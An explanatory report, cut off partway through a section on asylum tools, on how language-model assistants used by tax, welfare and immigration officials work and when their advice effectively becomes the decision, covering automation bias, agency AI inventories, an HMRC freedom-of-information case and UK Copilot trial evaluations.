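# AI assistants for officials in tax, welfare and immigration, and when their advice becomes the decision

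## How a case is decided and what the tools do

Tax offices, benefit agencies and immigration departments decide very large numbers of individual cases. American government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). Most such cases depend on a file of forms, letters, records and interview notes, and on an official, the public employee who handles or decides the case. Agencies have begun to give officials assistants built on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The assistants summarize the file, search the rules or draft the letter, and the official still signs. Whether the official still makes the decision depends a good deal on at what stage of the case the tool is used and how it changes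 the information the official sees.

### One claim, from filing to appeal

Carol Brandt, an invented claimant, packed orders in a warehouse, developed shoulder pain from the lifting, and resigned. A week later she filed for unemployment insurance, the temporary income that American states pay to people who lose work through no fault of their own.

At intake she gives her employer and her dates, and explains briefly that she quit because her shoulder could not take the work. The agency checks whether she earned enough in the qualifying period and notifies the employer, who may dispute the claim. She earned enough, but her resignation could disqualify her. All states disqualify workers who quit without good cause, and they can mostly define good cause themselves, according to NELP's *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Good Cause Quits Definitions*, a guide from an American workers' rights organisation.

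The official, whom the states call an adjudicator, now has to gather evidence. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's handbook for scoring the quality of these decisions (ET Handbook 301, 2012 revision), the agency is responsible for obtaining the facts and may not shift that duty to the claimant or the employer. Each party gets at least two business days to answer a request, and if one doesn't reply, the adjudicator must try again. In Colorado this process can take weeks, and Magesh and colleagues watched adjudicators copy questions from spreadsheets they had built up over years in the job. Brandt receives a questionnaire. In her ninth answer she writes that two weeks before leaving she texted her shift supervisor to ask for a move to the labelling desk, and that he told her nothing was free. The employer's form confirms that she resigned for health reasons and adds that her packing job was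 still open.

The official uses these papers to decide what happened and, where accounts conflict, whom to believe. The official then has to find the rule that applies. Colorado's labour and employment code alone is nearly 400,000 words long, and there are also regulations, appeal precedents and the agency's own guide. The handbook describes a common pattern for workers who left because they physically could not do the job. Some states accept this as good cause, but generally only if the worker first tried alternatives such as a leave of absence or a transfer to lighter duties, or if trying would have been futile. The outcome therefore depends on the text message, because Brandt probably qualifies if she asked and the supervisor refused, but probably does not if she left without asking.

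The official applies the rule and writes a determination, which must state the material facts, the reasons, the legal conclusion with the section of law, and how to appeal. Some determinations then go through a quality review, which the handbook scores out of 100 with a pass mark of 95. If a critical fact is missing from the claimant's side and there is no documented attempt to get it, the case loses 5 points directly. It loses another 15 under the heading of law, because a reviewer cannot tell without the fact whether the official applied the law correctly, and so it fails with a score of 80. But a state that issues 100,000 or more of these determinations a year has to sample only 100 a quarter, so at that minimum reviewers see at most four in every thousand.

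Whoever loses can appeal to an administrative law judge and, in some states, to a board above the judge. In the Oregon Employment Appeals Board's *Employment Appeals Board Decision 2025-EAB-0320* (2025), the state had denied benefits to a worker who quit, a judge heard the case seven weeks later, and the board affirmed the disqualification. In *Employment Appeals Board Decision 2025-EAB-0238* (2025), the state had denied another worker benefits on the same ground, but the board reversed and the worker was not disqualified.

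Tax audits and asylum claims pass through much the same stages, though names and order vary by country.

| Stage | Unemployment claim | Tax audit | Asylum claim | The official's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Claim form, wage check | Selection of a return, opening letter | Registration and screening | Small on arithmetic, larger on which cases to open up |
| Gathering evidence | Questions to claimant and employer | Requests for accounts and receipts | Interview, documents, country reports | Wide: what to ask, when to stop |
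| Finding the facts | Why she left and what she tried first | What was earned and spent, and for what purpose | Whether the account is credible | Wide, above all where accounts conflict |
| Looking up the rule | State law and agency guide | Tax law for the year under audit | Refugee definition, case law, country guidance | Small, except where several rules could fit |
| Applying it | Was there good cause? | Was the expense deductible? | Is the fear well founded? | Wide where the rule uses open terms |
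| Writing reasons | Determination | Explanation of the adjustment | Decision letter | Some: which facts to mention |
| Review | Quality sample | Check by a manager or reviewer | Check by a senior colleague | Some: how much of the file to reopen |
| Appeal | Judge, then board | Internal appeal, then court | Tribunal or immigration judge | Passes to someone else |

### What goes into each tool and what comes out

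A summarising tool shortens a long text, such as Brandt's file or an interview transcript. Britain's Home Office has piloted one on asylum interviews. A retrieval tool answers a question from a fixed set of documents, usually the agency's rules and guidance, and shows the passages behind the answer. A drafting tool uses the case record and an instruction to write text for the official to edit, such as a letter, a list of questions or the reasons for a decision. Products often combine these functions, and "copilot" here means any language-model assistant that an official uses for them.

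Magesh and colleagues built a drafting tool with Colorado's labour department and tested it in a randomised trial. Officials use it at the evidence stage. One model reads the claim and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The official picks from these topics or types an instruction, and a second model drafts questions, which the official can reword, delete or add to. The tool affects which facts enter the file, but it doesn't recommend whether anyone should receive benefits.

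Narrow automation is older and often involves no language model. It uses a limited set of data to do one step, such as adding up wages, checking an identity document or sorting cases into queues. New Hampshire plans to have software compile the records for appeals, according to The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net*. If the step is arithmetic, an official can redo it. Sorting is riskier, because a case in the fast queue may never get the questions that a case in the slow queue gets.

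### How a model writes a summary

Software first breaks the file into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds an instruction such as "summarise this claim in 150 words". The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the instruction, the file and the summary so far. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the summary and repeats the process until it picks one that marks the end. When a file is too long for the model to process at once, a common workaround is to summarise it in parts and then summarise the summaries, but details can be lost at each step.

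This loop has no separate step that checks the finished summary against the file. It also doesn't mark the legally decisive sentence in the file, unless the tool's builders have added a step for that or the official has asked about that point. A 150-word limit forces out most of the file, so the decisive sentence can easily be lost. The most likely summary of a resignation gives the reason for leaving and the employer's reply, and may leave out an answer to question nine.

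The same mechanism can make the model invent details. People who quit over an injury have often seen a doctor, so "on medical advice" is a likely phrase in a summary of such a case, and the model may produce it even though Brandt's papers mention no doctor. An invention is easier to catch than an omission, because the official can search the papers for the doctor, while a summary that omits a fact gives the official nothing to look up.

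### How a retrieval tool finds a rule and answers from it

A retrieval tool searches the rulebook before it writes an answer. In advance, software splits the rulebook into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an official asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and compares its list *q* with each passage's list *p*, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, *q·p* / (|*q*||*p*|), which is 1 when the two point the same way. It then sends the closest few passages and the question to a language model, which writes the answer token by token as before. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes this as the standard design and argues that similarity of meaning is not enough for law, where the answer may depend on whether a provision was in force on a certain date or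 on which chapter sets its scope.

The simplest failure is retrieving the wrong passage. Suppose Brandt's official types "claimant left because of a health problem, is she eligible?" Close matches could include the rule that claimants must be able to work and the rule on medical leave, which both concern health but don't govern quitting. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on state unemployment law and found errors of this kind (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for the design). Sometimes the search missed the relevant provision, and sometimes the tool confused related legal concepts or misread an exception. Cutting a statute into pieces can make this worse, since an exception means little without the section it qualifies. One research tool in the comparison, the Statutory Research Assistant, keeps the statute's hierarchy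 and attaches to each provision its definitions, cross-references and parent provisions. It outperformed two commercial products.

A tool can also retrieve the right rule in the wrong version. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines cases in which a model answers correctly by itself but changes to a wrong answer once the search supplies a superseded document. In tax, favouring the newest text produces the opposite error, because an audit in 2026 of a return for 2022 generally needs the law as it stood for 2022. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a study of French tax law, calls this "current-law substitution" and describes it as the dominant one of four failures. The others are returning a version not yet in force, picking the wrong amendment when a question asks for the text before a particular reform, and collapsing a before-and-after comparison into a single version. Filtering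 by date helps. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), the tool identified the relevant date from the question and searched only provisions valid on that date. Without the filter, accuracy dropped substantially. The filter works only if someone has recorded when each provision began and ceased to apply, which is true of many statute books but probably of fewer internal guides.

### Advice and decision

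An advisory tool produces output that an official may accept, change or reject before anything takes effect. All four kinds of tool can be advisory. An automated decision has legal or similar effect and is made without meaningful human involvement, meaning that nobody with the authority, information and time to reach a different result reviews it. Some American states already issue automated determinations on limited questions, such as whether a claimant is available for work, based on the claimant's own answers. The U.S. Department of Labor's handbook permits this only where the facts lead to a single conclusion; otherwise an adjudicator must step in. Statutes define the boundary between advisory tools and automated decisions in their own terms. A de facto decision falls between the two. It is an advisory output that settles the outcome in practice, although an official signs the decision.

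One route to a de facto decision is automation bias: following a tool's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, or missing what the tool failed to flag. Researchers on automation, many of whom started with aircraft cockpits, call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. An official who writes "left on medical advice" because the summary contains the phrase, with a file on the desk that mentions no doctor, commits the first. An official who never asks about a transfer because the tool raised no such issue commits the second. (An error of omission is thus the official's error, though an omission in a summary is often what causes it.)

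Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, similarly describe automation bias as undue deference to automated systems, in which people disregard contrary information or stop looking for more. In their experiments, however, they apply a stricter test: whether people follow an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. By that measure, an official who defers equally to software and to a senior colleague shows no automation bias, even if both are wrong and the claimant loses as a result.

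The same paper distinguishes automation bias from selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person concerned. For example, an official who thinks warehouse workers quit on a whim might accept a tool's doubts about Brandt but question its doubts about an accountant. Underreliance is the reverse of automation bias, when an official rejects or ignores correct output. Training that makes officials suspicious of every output can reduce automation bias but increase underreliance, so any remedy has to be judged by its effect on both.

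### A summary that recommends nothing

Brandt's official might work from a summary that reads: "Claimant resigned from a packing role because of shoulder pain caused by lifting. Employer confirms the resignation and the health reason and states that the role remained available." Every statement is accurate, and the summary contains no score, flag or suggested result, but it leaves out the text message.

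What happens next depends on how the official interprets the summary, which doesn't mention whether Brandt tried any alternatives before leaving. One who knows the rule on alternatives may notice the omission, open the file and find answer nine. Another may telephone Brandt and ask. A third, with a queue waiting, assumes that she tried nothing else and denies the claim. That official's reasoning is ordinary, and the law, correctly chosen, leads to denial on those facts. The official had wide discretion over what to ask and what to believe, as the table shows, but did not use it because the summary had already narrowed the facts.

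In principle, an agency could test whether the summary settled the case by giving the full file to the same official, or a comparable one, and seeing whether the outcome changes. Routine statistics would not reveal this. Agencies can count an override rate, the share of a tool's outputs that officials change or reject, but this summary contains no recommendation to override. If the agency counted edits to the summary, it would record this one as accepted without change.

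A second tool later in the process may not help. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave four widely available AI systems Colorado's unemployment law and guidance, along with cases that were missing critical facts. On average the systems recognised only 15% of these cases as undecidable, and mostly ruled the claimant eligible or ineligible. The researchers had removed the facts on purpose rather than losing them in a summary, but a drafting tool working from Brandt's summary would face the same kind of gap and could well produce a fluent denial.

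Their remedy is directly relevant to her case. The system first lists the requirements *R* that the law sets, then compares them with the stated facts *F* and collects the unsupported ones into a gap *G* = {*r* ∈ *R* : *r* is not satisfied by *F*}. It proceeds to a result only if *G* is empty, and otherwise reports what is missing. Given the faulty summary, this check should list "alternatives before leaving" as unaddressed, so the official could ask about it rather than have to interpret its absence. The check would help less if the summary contained an invented fact, because the requirement would then wrongly appear to be satisfied.

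Without such a check, Brandt is the person best placed to notice the error, because she knows she sent the message. The denial notice has to give her the facts and reasons behind it. If it states that she did not ask her employer for other work before resigning, she can see the mistake and appeal. But if it repeats the summary and adds that this is not good cause, she may not learn that the text message mattered.

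## What public records show is in use

Someone outside an agency who wants to know whether software had a part in a case like Brandt's can look in a few places. Some agencies publish an inventory or register of their AI tools. Audit offices report on how agencies manage the tools, sometimes after seeing unpublished lists. Anyone can also question an agency under a freedom-of-information law, although the agency may refuse to answer.

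The United States goes furthest in making agencies list their AI tools. Federal law requires each agency to keep an inventory of its current and planned uses of AI and to publish one every year. The published list can still include less than half of an agency's uses.

### What the tax offices have

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax office, gives the most detailed account of one agency's tools. GAO, which investigates agencies for Congress, used the IRS's internal inventory of AI uses as well as its public one. The internal inventory had 126 active uses in June 2025, compared with 10 in the first public inventory in August 2022. However, "active" covers any stage before retirement, and 77 of the 126 were still in development.

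Many of these tools have little to do with decisions about individual taxpayers. The IRS classed 59 as improving its internal operations, for example by rewriting old computer code, reading data off paper forms or answering employees' questions about their benefits. Another 24 serve taxpayers, and 13 of those are voice bots and chatbots, which together handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season. The remaining 43 deal with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of them were in operation. However, a few of the "internal" tools rank tax returns by their risk of noncompliance, and the agency's Chief Data and Analytics Officer agreed that these could just as reasonably be classed as compliance tools.

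Few of GAO's examples are assistants that answer officials' questions or summarise for them. The Criminal Investigation unit has a chatbot that explains cryptocurrency transactions to its staff, and some officials get AI summaries of their Microsoft Teams meetings. The tools used most directly in taxpayers' cases mostly produce scores.

In IRS audit selection, a model searches a large volume of returns or fraud reports for anomalies or the riskiest cases. In most of the compliance uses, it then gives a risk score or recommends an audit or investigation, and an IRS official reviews that output and decides whether to pursue the case. But the score also affects which returns the official sees. An official can read a flagged return and reject the flag if it is wrong, but probably has no occasion to correct a low score on a return that nobody opened.

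The IRS developed one of these models to help select returns for research audits, and two other business units now use it to select returns that look noncompliant for audit. All three applications shared one inventory entry. GAO wanted them listed separately, since each unit deals with different taxpayers and the risks may differ. Each application might also count separately as "high-impact", a federal label that brings extra risk-management duties. IRS officials disagreed, saying all three had a similar goal. GAO has the better argument if the question is how much weight officials give to a score, because each unit could instruct its staff differently and a single entry would conceal that.

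The choices of a model that selects tax returns for audit can at least be checked, because an audit usually shows whether the return was wrong. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), concerns the use of these results and, according to its full title, the agency's processes for evaluating performance. IRS officials told GAO that cuts to enforcement staff will mean fewer audits, and so less data for retraining the models when tax law changes. One official said the agency might never deploy a model that ranks returns for audit, because the programme may have nobody left to do the audits.

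According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), the tax office had 43 of its own AI models in production in May 2024. Its uses of AI included assessing noncompliance risk and helping to draft communications, and one group of models dealt with claims for work-related expenses. By June 2024, it had also approved eight publicly available generative AI tools as low risk for staff.

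The auditors found that the tax office did not have enough central information about its AI use to govern it effectively. By August 2024, 74% of the models in production lacked the completed data ethics assessment that the office's own rules required. The auditors found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models that the office built and deployed between July 2023 and May 2024. The office did some monitoring of its models for work-related expenses, but the reports had no baseline for measuring the models' effect. The tax office accepted all seven recommendations and was working towards agency-wide monitoring by December 2026, so these findings may be out of date.

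### Immigration

The U.S. Department of Homeland Security includes the agencies that guard the border, deport people and decide immigration applications. Its 2025 inventory lists 238 uses of AI, and the largest group, 86, is for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides the applications, accounts for a small share. The policy site Immigration Impact counted 18 active USCIS uses in the 2024 inventory, compared with 59 at Customs and Border Protection and 23 at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

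FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, described an inventory entry from 2024 or earlier for a USCIS "evidence classifier", which uses machine learning to tag unlabelled pages within an application. The stated purpose is to save time. An application may arrive as one long scan containing a birth certificate, a lease and bank statements, with no breaks between them. If the software tags the pages by type, an officer who needs proof that a couple live together can go straight to the lease.

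This is narrow automation that makes no recommendations. But if the software tags the lease as a bank statement, an officer who relies on the tags may conclude that the couple sent no lease and ask for one, or refuse the application for lack of evidence, while an officer who reads the whole file will find it. The effect would resemble that of Brandt's summary, except that the page is still in the file under the wrong name. How often this happens depends on the classifier's error rate and on how officers read the files, and neither can be determined from an inventory's description of the tool's purpose.

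ICE has deployed AI to translate and extract information from emails and mobile phones. According to Just Security, a law and policy forum, the Department of Homeland Security rated these tools as not affecting people's rights because a human reviews the output. Just Security objects that the information may still enter an investigation or prosecution, and that people tend to defer to automated output. The second objection is stronger, because the department's rating assumed that reviewers catch the tools' mistakes, and that assumption needs evidence.

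### The deployments side by side

The table lists the tools that public bodies or their auditors have confirmed, and one welfare tool, Colorado's drafting assistant, which its developers described in a research paper.

| Agency | Tool | Stage of the case | Kind of output | What the official does with it | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | Compliance and fraud models | Selection for audit or investigation | Usually a risk score or recommendation | Reviews it and decides whether to pursue the case | 18 in operation, June 2025 |
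| IRS | Criminal Investigation chatbot | Gathering evidence | Answers about cryptocurrency transactions | May consult it | Available to staff, June 2025 |
| Australian Taxation Office | Models built in house | Assessing noncompliance risk, among others | Predictions from data | Not specified in the audit's summary | 43 in production, May 2024 |
| Australian Taxation Office | Eight public generative AI tools | No fixed stage | Generated content | Must follow the office's policy on such tools | Approved as low risk, June 2024 |
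| USCIS | Evidence classifier | Gathering evidence | Tags on unlabelled pages | Reads and weighs the pages | In an inventory from 2024 or earlier |
| ICE | Translation and extraction tools | Gathering evidence | Translated text, extracted information | Reviews the output | Deployed, date unclear |
| Colorado's labour department | Drafting tool for unemployment claims | Gathering evidence | Topics to follow up, draft questions | Picks topics, then rewords, deletes or adds questions | Randomised trial, published 2026 |

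An agency missing from the table may still use AI. The table omits the large welfare bodies, such as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the U.S. Social Security Administration, France Travail and Norway's NAV. It also omits BAMF, the German asylum office, and Canada's immigration department, although lawyers have argued in court over the Canadian department's Chinook software.

Almost every tool in the table is used early in a case. None writes the final decision, and in most rows the official looks at the output and continues with the case. The table therefore supports the agencies' claim that people still decide, but only as a description of how the agencies intended the tools to work.

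### What an inventory leaves out

Some gaps in the public record are deliberate, because agencies may withhold uses they consider sensitive, along with some research projects and common commercial products. In December 2024 the IRS published 49 uses, while its internal list had 107. By June 2025 the internal list had grown to 126, of which 65 were either sensitive or exempt research. GAO (2026) released details of 57 uses in a supplement to its audit. Compliance tools are likely to be withheld, since a tax office has reason not to explain how it finds evaders. In one IRS inventory, FedScoop found only two tools in use that helped fight fraud, whereas GAO counted 18 compliance and fraud tools in operation. The two counts may differ in date and definition, but the public list would still give a reader a misleading idea of what the agency does.

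Other tools are missing because nobody reported them. The IRS inventory at first omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities. The officials overseeing the contract told GAO they had not known it involved AI. The inventory also left out several tools that gather online information for criminal cases. Staff in the unit that uses them said that the federal rules on commercial products had been unclear, and that listing the tools might have exposed investigative information to outsiders. They planned to submit seven more entries. According to an IRS procurement official, thousands of contract documents had not been examined, so other tools may also be missing.

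Tools that do reach the inventory can take years to appear. The IRS began work in November 2022 on software to spot possible insider threats among users of its systems, but the entry did not appear until June 2025. Eleven uses took at least a year to appear. A citizen who checked the inventory at the time of a decision could have found nothing and wrongly concluded that no tool was in use.

These delays also make growth hard to measure. IRS officials attributed some of the changes in their list to federal guidance, which required agencies to include every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. (A regression is a statistical formula for estimating one quantity from others.) Homeland Security's immigration agencies listed 39 uses in 2023 and 105 in 2024, but Immigration Impact notes that the White House budget office had meanwhile asked agencies to disclose more. At least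 some of the IRS's growth is real, since the agency started 84 of its 126 uses between June 2022 and June 2025.

GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 of the inventory entries. More than a quarter did not state the benefit the agency expected, and nearly a tenth did not give the tool's status or stage of development. The team responsible for the inventory had lost over three-quarters of its staff, and it suspended its quality reviews in early 2025. The IRS agreed to GAO's recommendations. A February 2026 policy sets out how the rules apply to contractors and sensitive tools, and restores expert review for high-impact uses. GAO still listed its recommendations on quality and internal guidance as open, and the next update is due in autumn 2026.

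Better entries would still reveal little about actual use, because the fields that GAO checked, such as purpose, expected benefit, status and responsible unit, describe a tool rather than how officials use it. To judge whether a risk score has become a de facto decision, an outsider would want to know how many cases it affected, how long officials spent on each and how often they overrode it. A low override rate would still be hard to interpret, because officials who reject one flag in fifty may be deferring to the model, or the model may be accurate.

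Error rates are missing for a more basic reason, which is that some agencies have not measured them. The Australian auditors found no continuing monitoring of the newer models. The IRS has a similar problem with its chat tools for tax collection. Glover (2026), in *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*, reported that the inspector general thought the agency should develop a process to gauge their accuracy. Taxpayers, not officials, use those tools, but the tools' accuracy is easier to measure than that of audit selection, where results exist only for audited returns.

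Auditors can fill some of these gaps, but so far they have mostly examined how agencies manage the tools. Australia's Auditor-General wrote that her office would keep focusing on governance while it builds the skills for more technical audits of how the tools operate. The office's finding that a model lacks an ethics assessment is good evidence of weak control, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong or that officials follow it blindly.

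### HMRC and the research tax credits

In December 2023 Tom Elsbury, the founder of a business that specialises in tax relief for research and development (R&D), asked HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, how the team that checks R&D claims was using large language models. His questions included whether it used them to support decisions or justify penalties, what rules it had on human oversight and whether anyone had studied their accuracy. HMRC contested the request, though an inventory might be expected to include this kind of information.

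HMRC replied in January 2024 that it held the information but would not release it, because disclosure could prejudice the collection of tax. It gave the same answer in May after an internal review. In September, during an investigation by the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom-of-information law in Britain, HMRC said that its answer had been a mistake and refused to confirm or deny that it held anything. The Commissioner accepted this in November 2024, reasoning that would-be fraudsters are less confident of succeeding if they cannot tell what HMRC has.

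HMRC argued that publishing details of its projects and technology would show criminals its methods and where it concentrates its resources. It said R&D relief attracts criminals because it can pay money out to companies as well as reduce their tax. It feared that damage to its compliance work would make ordinary taxpayers less honest. It also said enough was already public about how it polices the relief. HMRC conceded that publication would, on the face of it, reassure people that its checks were fair.

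The argument about evasion is strong for a model that selects claims, because a claimant who knew the criteria could write a claim to avoid them. It is much weaker for a tool that drafts a letter once an enquiry is open. Elsbury's request covered both uses, and HMRC did not distinguish between them when it refused.

The First-tier Tribunal ruled against HMRC and the Commissioner in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (August 2025). The panel found that HMRC had argued that a plain answer would cause harm but had supplied no evidence. It called HMRC's change of position untenable because HMRC had already confirmed twice that it held the information. It also thought that refusing to answer was itself harmful, because it reinforced the belief that HMRC officers were using AI, perhaps without permission, and this discouraged honest companies from claiming relief. Elsbury had told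 the panel of small businesses that repaid relief of £5,000 to £10,000 rather than go through an enquiry. Part of the panel's reasoning is in a confidential annex.

The panel found, on the balance of probabilities, that letters from HMRC indicated the use of AI, but it did not find that AI had decided a claim. The evidence was Elsbury's account of American spellings, frequent dashes and passages that did not fit the facts of the claim. The Commissioner did not attend the hearing, and nobody challenged that account. Spelling and punctuation are weak evidence, because a template or a spellchecker set to American English could produce similar text. Factual errors are more worrying, but an overworked official could make the same mistakes without AI.

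The tribunal gave HMRC 35 working days to state whether it held the information that Elsbury had requested and, if it did, either to supply it or to refuse again with reasons. The order was also narrower than some descriptions of it. Craggs (2025), for example, wrote in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* that HMRC must say whether, and if so when, it used AI in deciding to reject claims.

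HMRC eventually answered that its R&D compliance team had not used generative AI, and that the technology was "not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of ‘cover-up’ over staff’s unauthorised use of AI*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that advisers disputed this, saying individual caseworkers had used AI tools on R&D claims in 2023, although it was not official policy. One unnamed source said HMRC had disciplined "a number of people" in its small business compliance directorate for using AI in correspondence. Elsbury called HMRC's reply "smoke and mirrors". HMRC repeated its denial. It said that a human opens, manages and decides every enquiry, and that staff who misuse AI would face disciplinary action.

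The advisers' claims rest on unnamed sources, and HMRC has denied them on the record. But if the advisers are right, no inventory would have revealed the practice, because an agency cannot list a tool that its staff use without telling it. HMRC's assurance about human decisions would not settle whether the model had made the decision, either. Elsbury had wondered whether officers were typing prompts such as "reject with reasons". An officer who typed that after studying the claim would have used the model to write up a decision already made, while one who pasted in the claim and asked whether it qualified might have let the model decide. In both cases the company would have received a refusal, and it could not have told which had happened without seeing the prompts.

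## Government pilots and the time they report saved

Inventories usually list saving officials time as an assistant's purpose. To find out whether a tool does this, agencies run pilots in which some staff use it for a few months and report back. British departments have published results from several, including three that tested the same Microsoft product with civil servants in general. The Home Office also tested tools made for officials who decide asylum claims, in two pilots that are more directly relevant to who makes the decision. In all five, nearly all the figures for time saved come from staff describing their own work.

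### Three trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a language-model assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It drafts and summarises text, and can search any document the user has permission to open. Microsoft sells it for general office work, not for deciding cases.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest trial. In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 staff at 12 organisations, including HMRC and the Home Office, received licences. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 of them estimated in a survey how much time the tool saved them on an average day, choosing from bands that ran from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The researchers took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working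 days a year.

The trial had no comparison group, so the 26-minute figure depends on users' guesses about how long the same day's work would have taken without the tool. The people who answered were probably keener on the tool than other licence holders. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The Government Digital Service acknowledged that it could not establish how people spent the time they saved. Even so, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the result as evidence of significant productivity gains, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* (2025).

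The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, studied the use of its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. It then asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording each task they used the tool for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department could use 300 diaries, a response rate of 32%.

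The department's main improvement was to correct for wasted effort. For each task, it first subtracted the time taken with the tool from the estimated time without it. If the person had thrown the output away, or had done the task only because the tool was there, the department instead counted the time spent as a loss. Suppose someone spends half an hour generating pictures for a talk that would otherwise have had none, and thinks that drawing them would have taken two hours. The basic calculation gives a saving of an hour and a half, but the corrected one gives a loss of half an hour. The correction cut the average saving on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of 0.5. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

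Multiplying each corrected saving by the number of times people recorded that task gives about 25 minutes per respondent per working day. This is very close to the cross-government figure, although the department warns against comparing its results with other departments'. The agreement offers limited reassurance because both figures depend on people's guesses about how long tasks would have taken without the tool, and enthusiasm for it could inflate both.

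The department therefore watched 11 people do short exercises, some with the tool and some without. Those with the tool summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, compared with nearly 42 minutes for those without, and their summaries were more accurate. They made slides in about 11 minutes rather than 18 and a half, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy while the others scored 5. In the spreadsheet exercise they were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had shown a saving on data analysis. With two or three people in each group, any of these differences could come from individual skill. The slides still show a weakness of surveys about time, which would count the faster, less accurate work as a saving.

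The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive. Measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, and the department collected little data on it, so the finding doesn't show that productivity stayed flat. The department also consulted six colleagues without licences, who had noticed no improvement. Its blog post *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) gives the satisfaction scores and the time savings but omits the finding on productivity.

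The third trial had a comparison group. For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) surveyed 1,716 of its 3,549 licence holders and 2,535 staff without licences about the time they spent each day on eight routine tasks. DWP did not allocate licences at random, since staff volunteered or colleagues nominated them, and it took no measurements before the trial. The analysts tried to compensate by adjusting statistically for differences between the two groups.

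Before any adjustment, users spent 10 minutes less than non-users. Adjusting for grade, age, job and health brought this to 11 minutes, and adding interest in AI raised it to 19, the published figure. DWP suggests that people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on such tasks anyway, so the raw comparison understates the saving. That may be right, but nearly half of the published saving depends on how users remembered their original interest in AI months after they had started using the tool. DWP acknowledges that a good or bad experience with it could have affected their memory.

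The published figure is also easy to misread. The 19 minutes a day that DWP describes as saved across eight tasks is the average of eight separate savings, which range from 9 minutes on meeting notes to 26 on searching for information and add up to 155 minutes. Few users can have believed they were saving that much, because only 30% claimed more than one hour a day when DWP asked them directly. DWP counted each time band at its lower limit. If users' direct answers are scored that way, they average about 28 minutes a day, and if they are scored at the midpoints, as in the cross-government trial, they average about 37.

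| Trial | Licences | Comparison | Measure of time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 across 12 organisations | None | Bands chosen by 7,115 users | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000, about 70% to volunteers | None for the diaries, 5 people for the exercises | 300 diaries, 11 people observed | 1.3 hours per document drafted, a loss of 0.6 hours on scheduling, no robust evidence of higher productivity |
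| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549, central office staff only | 2,535 non-users | Surveys on eight routine tasks | 19 minutes a day, averaged over the tasks |

None of the three shows what happens when an official handles a claim. DWP gave no licences to frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres, the offices where claimants meet officials. Microsoft's publicity for the cross-government trial quotes a DWP "work coach" who used the tool to help a self-employed customer. That is hard to reconcile with DWP's account, but DWP is the better authority on who held its licences. The cross-government trial included "operational delivery" staff, a group that covers caseworkers, and they were among the most satisfied users. But satisfaction is a poor guide to speed. In Colorado's randomised trial, officials liked a tool that did not necessarily save them time.

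Some of the reported time savings may have come from less checking. For 48% of the meeting notes and 51% of the emails, respondents at the Department for Business and Trade said in their diaries that they had spent less time checking than they would have without the tool. This may be sensible for an email about a room booking, but in a case file it could mean that the official no longer sees the facts needed to reject the tool's output.

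### What the asylum tools do

An asylum decision depends heavily on an interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The official may have to reread it before writing the decision, and must also find the government's information on the country the claimant fled. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes one tool for each of these tasks. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by a campaigner at the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, and a co-author at SOAS University of London.

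Asylum Case Summarisation summarises interview transcripts. Some officials in the pilot said the summaries reminded them of the basis of the claim. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot version simple, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search the whole interview for its source. Some officials said the summaries saved them little time for this reason.

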